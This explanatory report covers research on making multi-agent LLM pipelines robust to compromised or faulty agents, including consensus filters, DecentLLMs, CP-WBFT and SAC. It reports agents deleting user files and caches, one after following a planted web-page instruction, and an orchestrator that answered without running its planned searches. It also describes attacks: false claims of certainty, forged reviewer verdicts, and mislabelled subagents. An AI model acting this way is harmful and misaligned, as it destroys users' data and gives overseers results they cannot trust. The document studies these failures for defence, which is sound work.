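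In theory, fifteen honest agents can reach agreement despite seven traitors, because the total of 22 agents equals 3 × 7 + 1. Without the filter, the groups failed well below that limit. With six traitors, none of 30 runs succeeded, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some algorithm can reach agreement; agents may not find one by themselves.

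With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly every run, even with more than seven traitors. Anand and Pappas point out that their traitors pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Another likely reason is that the 3f + 1 bound allows for traitors who equivocate, and these did not.

The filter also worked when its setting was wrong. Anand and Pappas set it to expect six traitors and ran ten trials with each actual number:

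| Actual traitors | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

A designer needs only an upper limit on the number of traitors. Ten trials is a small sample, and the rate for unfiltered groups with two traitors ranged from 10% to 70% across similar sets of runs. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered groups is too large and consistent to be chance.

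In networks where agents hear only from their neighbours, each agent filters what its neighbours send. Anand and Pappas tested this filtering on one densely connected network and found little improvement, because the agents there already agreed in most runs with up to four traitors. An agent needs at least 2f + 1 numbers (three when f = 1) to have any left after filtering. The filter can't help the deployer, which has only one source.

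The filter works much less well against a more skilful attacker, so the near-perfect results in the earlier study depended partly on unskilled attackers. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar filter on groups of three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B. Without an attacker, the groups agreed in 46% of games. The filter raised agreement from 30% to 66% against an attacker that chose numbers at random, but only from 14% to 23% against one trained to disrupt the groups.

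The filter also works only on values that can be ordered. A pipeline could use it to agree on a budget or a time estimate, but not to choose between "test server" and "production server", which have no middle value to keep.

### Stronger models

The small models in these studies are much less capable than those companies now use as agents. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on an easier task. Groups of 4 to 16 agents, with no traitors, had to agree on 0 or 1 by messaging their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, o4-mini 92% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 69% of the time.

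Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85% of these tasks, but its success rate fell to nearly zero with 100 agents. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes a study of ten models that had to choose between two equally good options. All ten tended to follow the majority, but in larger groups this tendency was weaker and agreement took longer. Following the majority works well with two options because one usually leads from the start, but it helps less in a game with 51 numbers.

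The most recent models do well on one realistic task and unevenly on another. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, had agents from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families estimate how many workers a business would need in each of three roles. Each agent held one private fact, and the group had ten rounds to exchange estimates. In the first task, four agents only had to combine their facts. In the second, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Gao counted a group as agreeing if its members' final estimates differed by at most one worker in each role:

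| Task | Agreement when agents explained their estimates | Agreement when they sent only numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the facts | 92.9% | 8.8% |
| Reconcile the facts | 41.7% | 15.8% |

In the second task, when agents explained their estimates, Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups agreed on an accurate answer in all 40 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 groups in 38. None of the three GPT-5.6 models did so in more than five. In 30% of all the runs with explanations, the median estimate was accurate but the agents still disagreed. Gao had told them that the median would decide the outcome and had never asked them to agree, so they had little reason to settle their remaining differences.

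A pipeline that limits messages to fixed fields to keep planted instructions from spreading may lose the gain from explanations. One compromise would be to give each fact its own field, with its source, though Gao didn't test this.

Stronger models fail less often at plain agreement, but they still have trouble with large groups and complicated facts. Gao's groups contained no traitors, so they don't show whether a single traitor would still stall a group of frontier models. El Mir and colleagues tested somewhat older large models with a traitor that promised to hunt the stag and then hunted the hare. The honest agents noticed within a round but still hunted the stag half the time. Groups that included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed to cooperate. In this game, however, one traitor makes success impossible whatever the others do.

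Nearly all these experiments involve peers, each with its own vote or value, so the results apply more to several copies of an orchestrator trying to agree than to a deployer that receives orders. The closest to a test with a coordinator is a version of the stag hunt in which one agent is the hub and the others see only its messages. Honest agents hunted the stag 13% of the time when the hub was the traitor and 28% when the traitor was one of the others.

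### Putting the protocol in code

*IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for tasks that need only some of the agents to act together, such as a hunt that takes three hunters out of five. Mao and colleagues write that developers can add it to language-model agents through "simple prompt instructions" instead of code, and that an agent that fails to follow the instructions counts as malicious. The experiments in their 2025 summary used game environments, including a predator-prey hunt and StarCraft, and did not test prompted language models.

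Confused agents count towards f, so they leave less room for traitors. Suppose seven agents can tolerate two faults, and each honest agent independently makes a protocol mistake on 10% of jobs. The chance that more than two agents are faulty on a given job is about 3% with no traitors, 11% with one and 41% with two. If tested code runs the protocol, nearly all of the tolerance is left for traitors and for errors in the models' answers.

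The experiments support using code for the steps that need no judgement. Berdoz and colleagues' agents failed at a game that a simple rule would have won, and Anand and Pappas fixed most failures by sorting and trimming a list. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports that, among small models, the pattern of connections is little help in predicting where a group will end up. Classical results predict a group's behaviour from its connections and a fixed update rule, so they give little guidance when a model chooses each update freely.

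Code can also turn a stall into a clear failure. Once messages are arriving on time, the protocol in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) always commits to a result or explicitly aborts within one round. It is certain to commit only if at least 2f + 1 honest agents support the result. An abort would let the upgrade pipeline alert the user immediately, instead of leaving its agents to argue for 50 rounds.

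The same lesson seems to apply to programming. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared teams that organised themselves with teams whose members had preassigned jobs. The self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the preassigned teams. Agents in the self-organised teams wrote to the same file at once, overwrote one another's work, and started on functions before the parts they depended on were ready. Ordinary software can prevent simultaneous writes by locking a file while one agent edits it.

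If the upgrade pipeline ran three copies of the orchestrator, the programs around them would compare the forms and stop the job unless two matched before a deadline. Those programs would handle the voting and any traitors, so the models would not need to be told about either.

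## Combining agents' answers when some are compromised

A program can compare orders from three copies of an orchestrator if each order is a form with a few fields. Free-text results are harder to compare. Suppose the tests fail after the library upgrade and the pipeline asks seven coders why. They may return seven differently worded explanations, some mistaken and one perhaps written by a compromised agent, and the pipeline needs a way to choose between them. The agents could vote on a leader's explanation, a separate panel could mark all seven, the pipeline could accept the most confident coder's explanation, or each coder could mark the others' work. Each scheme relies on a different part of the system.

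### Marking every answer instead of voting on one

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, by Jo and Park, argues against both fixed and rotating leaders. A bad leader wastes at least one round, and rounds are slow when each vote requires a call to a language model. Rotation doesn't help much if several bad leaders come up in a row.

A leader can also lower the quality of the result without misbehaving. Suppose a leader and six other agents each have an answer, and the others vote for the leader's answer whenever it is better than their own. If the leader's answer is the fourth best, the three agents with worse answers vote for it. With the leader's own vote, it has four of the seven votes, so the group adopts it and never considers the three better answers.

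Jo and Park's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

1. The user sends the question to every worker agent, and each worker answers it without seeing the others' answers.
2. The workers send their answers to a separate group of evaluator agents. Each evaluator gives every answer a mark from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or strays from the question.
3. The evaluators exchange their marks, combine them for each answer, and choose the answer with the highest combined marks.
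4. Each evaluator reports the chosen answer to the user, who looks for the one that most of them report.

Workers and evaluators use a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation, which requires a known limit on delays. To combine the marks, each evaluator treats an answer's five marks from evaluator k as a point Aₖ in five-dimensional space. It then finds the point z that minimises

‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖

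where n is the number of evaluators. This point, the geometric median, has the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. With a single criterion it would be the ordinary median.

On 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a leader-based system that needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. For the leader-based systems, Jo and Park assumed that the leader always had the worst answer that could still win the vote, instead of running real leaders, which would sometimes do better. With nine workers, that is the fourth best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth best under the majority rule. The speed comparison also assumed the worst case, with one bad leader after another. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many agents were bad, while the time for the leader-based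 systems rose almost in proportion to the number of bad agents.

Another test used one question with ten answers, one of them from a dishonest worker. Eight honest evaluators marked the answers, and Jo and Park added dishonest ones who gave full marks to the dishonest answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but failed with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. Jo and Park explain that the geometric median is easier to shift when honest evaluators disagree.

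Based on the published marks, a plain average would have failed with six dishonest evaluators, so the geometric median tolerated only one more than the average. The ordinary median of each answer's total marks would still have picked a correct answer with seven.

Honest evaluators also have to judge well. In the same example, the winning answer was correct and scored 88.2 out of 100, but a wrong answer scored 83.0 and another correct one only 55.6. The dishonest answer scored 28.5, partly because Jo and Park simulated dishonest workers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random. A plausible wrong answer would be much harder to catch. The evaluators were far stronger models than the workers, and the comparison doesn't show how many questions one evaluator would have answered correctly alone.

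For the upgrade pipeline, the most useful feature is that the user's question goes straight to the workers. Evaluators who also had the user's request could give a low mark to a plan to install on production, though this is an inference.

### Weighting answers by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CP-WBFT, a scheme that uses the agents' confidence, rather than evaluators, to decide which answer wins. In one version, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 1 along with its answer. The other uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers and estimates whether the answer is right. The probe is about 84% to 85% accurate on maths problems, but it works only on models whose internals are accessible.

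The agents then combine their answers in two steps:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours in the network, and switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident.
2. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

Zheng and colleagues tested CP-WBFT on networks of seven agents, six of which they counted as Byzantine. The tasks were ten maths word problems and ten questions from XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless questions that sound dangerous. With the probe, the group's answer was right every time, whatever the shape of the network. With stated confidence, it was right on 90% to 100% of the maths problems but only 20% to 40% of the XSTest questions.

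Zheng and colleagues found that groups of language-model agents often gave the right answer when six of the seven agents were faulty, even without confidence weighting. They write that such agents often exceed the classical limit, which requires fewer than a third of the nodes to be faulty.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

The experiments do not refute the one-third bound, partly because the six "Byzantine" agents were not trying to deceive anyone. In the runs that used agents' stated confidence, they were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, which was weaker at maths than the one honest agent, GPT-4o-mini, but had the same instructions. When every agent could reach every other, 70% of initial answers to the maths problems were correct, or about 4.9 out of seven on average. Even if the honest agent was always right, about four of the six Byzantine agents were right too, so an ordinary majority vote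 would probably have done well.

In a harder test of the probe, Zheng and colleagues chose questions that an older Llama model got wrong and a newer one got right, then used six copies of the older model and one of the newer. On every question, the probe identified the one agent that was right at the start. This shows only that the probe can recognise honest mistakes on a few hand-picked questions. An attacker who controlled an agent's machine could report any probe reading, so the probe can protect against attackers only if someone trustworthy runs both it and the models.

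The problem also differs from the generals' problem because an agent can work out the answer by itself. In one of the maths questions, a garden has ten yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple together, which makes 35 flowers. All seven agents received the question intact, so an honest one could ignore its neighbours and still be right. A lieutenant can't work out the commander's order through reasoning alone, nor can the deployer work out whether the user approved the deployment to production.

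When the agents formed a chain and used the probe, the group's answer was always right, but on average only three of the seven agents ended up holding it. A correct group answer is not enough to satisfy IC1, which requires every loyal lieutenant to act on the same order. The group's answer also depends on a collector that gathers every agent's confidence and calculates the averages honestly, which the generals don't have.

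With six faulty agents out of seven, agreement means very little, because IC1 holds automatically when the single honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with. The bound is more informative with three faulty agents out of seven, where it implies that no procedure using oral messages can guarantee agreement among the four honest agents. The bound covers everything that faulty agents might do, whereas the experiments tested only one kind of behaviour.

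One result matters for pipelines with an orchestrator in the middle, because it comes from a star-shaped network, where the other agents communicate only through the centre. With the probe, all seven agents ended up with the right answer when the honest agent was at the centre, but only two did when it was at the edge, probably because it could convince only the centre. A malicious centre would presumably have ignored the honest agent.

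### An agent that claims to be certain

A dishonest agent can exploit CP-WBFT's rules by claiming to be certain of its answer. Suppose six agents answer 35 with a confidence of 0.9, and a compromised one answers 40 with a confidence of 1.0. If all seven can communicate directly, the other six switch to 40 in the first step.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, by Lee, Yun and colleagues, tested this. Compromised agents gave answers from a weaker model and always reported a confidence of 1.0. Most tests used four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one compromised one. The last row of the table had three compromised agents and no weak ones. It shows the accuracy of the strong agents before and after they exchanged answers over a fully connected network, for CP-WBFT and for Lee and colleagues' own scheme, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC):

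| Questions | Strong agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, competition maths | GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

In the last row, every strong agent solved every problem by itself, but under CP-WBFT they abandoned nine tenths of their correct answers. Using a better model doesn't prevent this if the rule makes it defer to whichever agent sounds most certain.

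### Letting each agent judge for itself

Under SAC, no agent reports its own confidence. Each agent marks the answers it receives, and the process works like this:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a mark between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer, without the mark, to its neighbours.
3. It marks each answer it receives. From those that scored lower than its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the most faulty neighbours it expects to have.
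4. It reads the remaining answers and their marks, and either revises its own answer or keeps it. The agents then repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

This adapts the previous section's filter for extreme numbers to free text. The marks rank the answers, and SAC discards only the lowest-ranked ones because an answer can't be too good.

The overhead is modest by classical standards but high for language models. Each agent makes one call at the start and two in every round, so seven agents and six rounds take 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls per question.

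### How well connected the agents must be

An agent with F neighbours or fewer might discard every answer it receives. SAC therefore needs a well-connected network, and Lee and colleagues measure this with a property called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. This rules out networks that could split into two groups whose agents receive answers mainly from within their own group.

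SAC requires an (F + 1)-robust network in which no reliable agent has more than F faulty neighbours. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer survives the filter. Even if every agent ignores F of its incoming links, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

The upgrade pipeline fails this condition even for F = 1, when the network must be 2-robust. If the coder is one group and the tester is the other, neither has two neighbours outside its group, because each is connected only to the orchestrator. The network would be 2-robust if all four agents could contact one another, because the smaller of any two groups would have at most two members, each with at least two neighbours outside the group.

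By the same reasoning, seven fully connected agents are 4-robust, which allows F = 3. Lamport and colleagues' bound requires ten nodes to tolerate three faults. SAC needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees that a reliable agent never keeps an answer it rates below all the reliable agents' answers. It doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree or that the answers they keep are right.

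In the experiments, SAC mostly prevented damage. With OpenAI's models, average accuracy across all seven agents changed by between −3.8 and +3.0 percentage points in the main tests. Smaller open models gained 1.1 to 6.5 points on the MATH-500 and commonsense questions, with the largest gains in maths, where the weak agents learned from the strong ones. On the harder AIME problems, these models lost 1.0 to 2.8 points. The strongest agents had little to learn from the others, and discussion could make them worse. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the HMMT problems fell from 100% before the discussion to 93% after it.

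Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SAC depends on how well the agents score answers. A weak, overconfident agent can discard correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only groups of seven and nine agents, and only one kind of attack, which relied mainly on false claims of certainty that SAC ignores. A more skilful attacker would write wrong answers that score highly, and the results give little evidence of how often that would succeed.

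### What each scheme has to trust

| Scheme | What must be trustworthy | How a compromised agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on a leader's answer | Enough voters who can recognise a bad answer | Waste a round each time it leads |
| DecentLLMs | A clear majority of evaluators, both honest and good at marking | Write a plausible wrong answer, or collude with other evaluators |
| CP-WBFT with stated confidence | Every agent's account of its own confidence | Claim to be certain |
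| CP-WBFT with the probe | Whoever runs the models and the probe | Report a false reading, if it controls its own machine |
| SAC | Each agent's own marking, and at most F faulty neighbours | Write a wrong answer that looks better than the right one |

SAC and DecentLLMs give a single compromised agent the least power, because it can't vouch for itself. But both depend on language models to grade answers, so they can still select a wrong answer if most of those models share the same mistake.

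All these schemes also assume that every agent has the real question. In the upgrade pipeline, the schemes could help choose between seven explanations of a failed test, because each coder can read the program and the error message. A designer could also apply each coder's proposed fix in a separate copy of the program and run the tests, which would give better evidence than any agent's marks. But if the question were whether the user approved production, the schemes would only combine seven versions of what the orchestrator said.

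### How often pipelines check a subagent's result

Many pipelines don't compare answers. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues examined 147 annotated records of agents working on two benchmarks, one of general research questions and one of software repairs. In 78 of them (53.1%), the orchestrator had accepted a single subagent's result without a quorum. None of these runs involved an attacker.

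Bappy and colleagues call the records production traces, although they come from benchmark runs. Their category seems broader than its description. In their example, the orchestrator planned four searches, ran none of them, and answered at the second step on the grounds that it knew the literature. The software repairs used only one agent, so there was no second result to compare. The 53.1% is therefore better understood as the share of runs that relied on an unchecked conclusion. All 147 runs had nevertheless received a perfect security score under the benchmark's own marking scheme.

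Bappy and colleagues then built a test pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator. They fed the orchestrator false plans and false verdicts in the reviewers' names, and in 79% to 83% of runs, depending on the model, it went ahead without checking. The pipeline recovered in at most 22% of runs across all the kinds of attack they tried. Adding reviewers is not enough if the orchestrator can accept a verdict without confirming where it came from.

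### When another subagent disagrees

An orchestrator can also receive a second opinion and ignore it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* using TrustFork, a benchmark in which an orchestrator acts through four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that serve the user. The orchestrator can't inspect or change files itself, so it depends on the subagents' reports, much as the deployer depends on the orchestrator's.

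The benchmark covers 16 model-harness combinations and about 27,800 valid runs. When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average, with individual systems ranging from 48% to 100%. These figures come from a language-model judge, which agreed with human experts on 92.7% of a sample of 96 runs. They also cover only the runs where a contradiction arose. When the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, no contradiction arose in 73.2% of tasks.

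Consulting every subagent reduced the share of tasks in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but it reduced the share in which the risk spread by only about five percentage points. When one of the four subagents recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

Two runs with the same orchestrator, each involving a web page with a planted instruction, show how much depends on somebody noticing the problem. In one, the orchestrator recognised the instruction as untrusted, and the user's file survived. In the other, nobody flagged it, and the subagent that fetched the page deleted the file. In a third run, a subagent cleaning up disk space deleted every cache directory. Another subagent checked the work only afterwards, and the run still ended as a success.

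The timing of the orchestrator's correction also made a large difference across the benchmark. With all four subagents consulted and contradicting evidence available, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% when it corrected itself later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the contradiction came from a subagent in the same model family, but in only 3.3% when it came from another family. Models from different families share many errors, but they may be more useful as dissenters than this overlap suggests.

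### Labels, signatures and missing replies

TrustFork's orchestrators also see a label for each subagent, such as its model or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own family. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, but in their published examples the tasks with altered labels also used a different set of models, which may explain part of the difference.

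They then tried three defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three harnesses. The table gives their score for harm at the end of a run, where 0 is safe and 100 is the worst:

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

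Proving that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three harnesses, though only slightly in OpenClaw. A proof of identity, like the orchestrator's signature, doesn't show that the message is right. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores in the full comparison, but it reduced final harm in only one harness. Requiring a check hardly changed final harm, although in OpenCode it raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

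The checks may have done so little partly because the harness often failed to deliver a safer response to the orchestrator, so that response could not be combined with the others. A safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode, 51.3% in Pi and 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator asked for.

This suggests that the harness, not the orchestrator, should enforce the comparison. Before a production installation, the harness could require replies from a fixed number of subagents, including at least one that had read the relevant files itself, and stop the installation if any reply contradicted the plan. The risky subagent could then block the installation by contradicting everything, so the harness should send each dispute to a person, along with the files in question.
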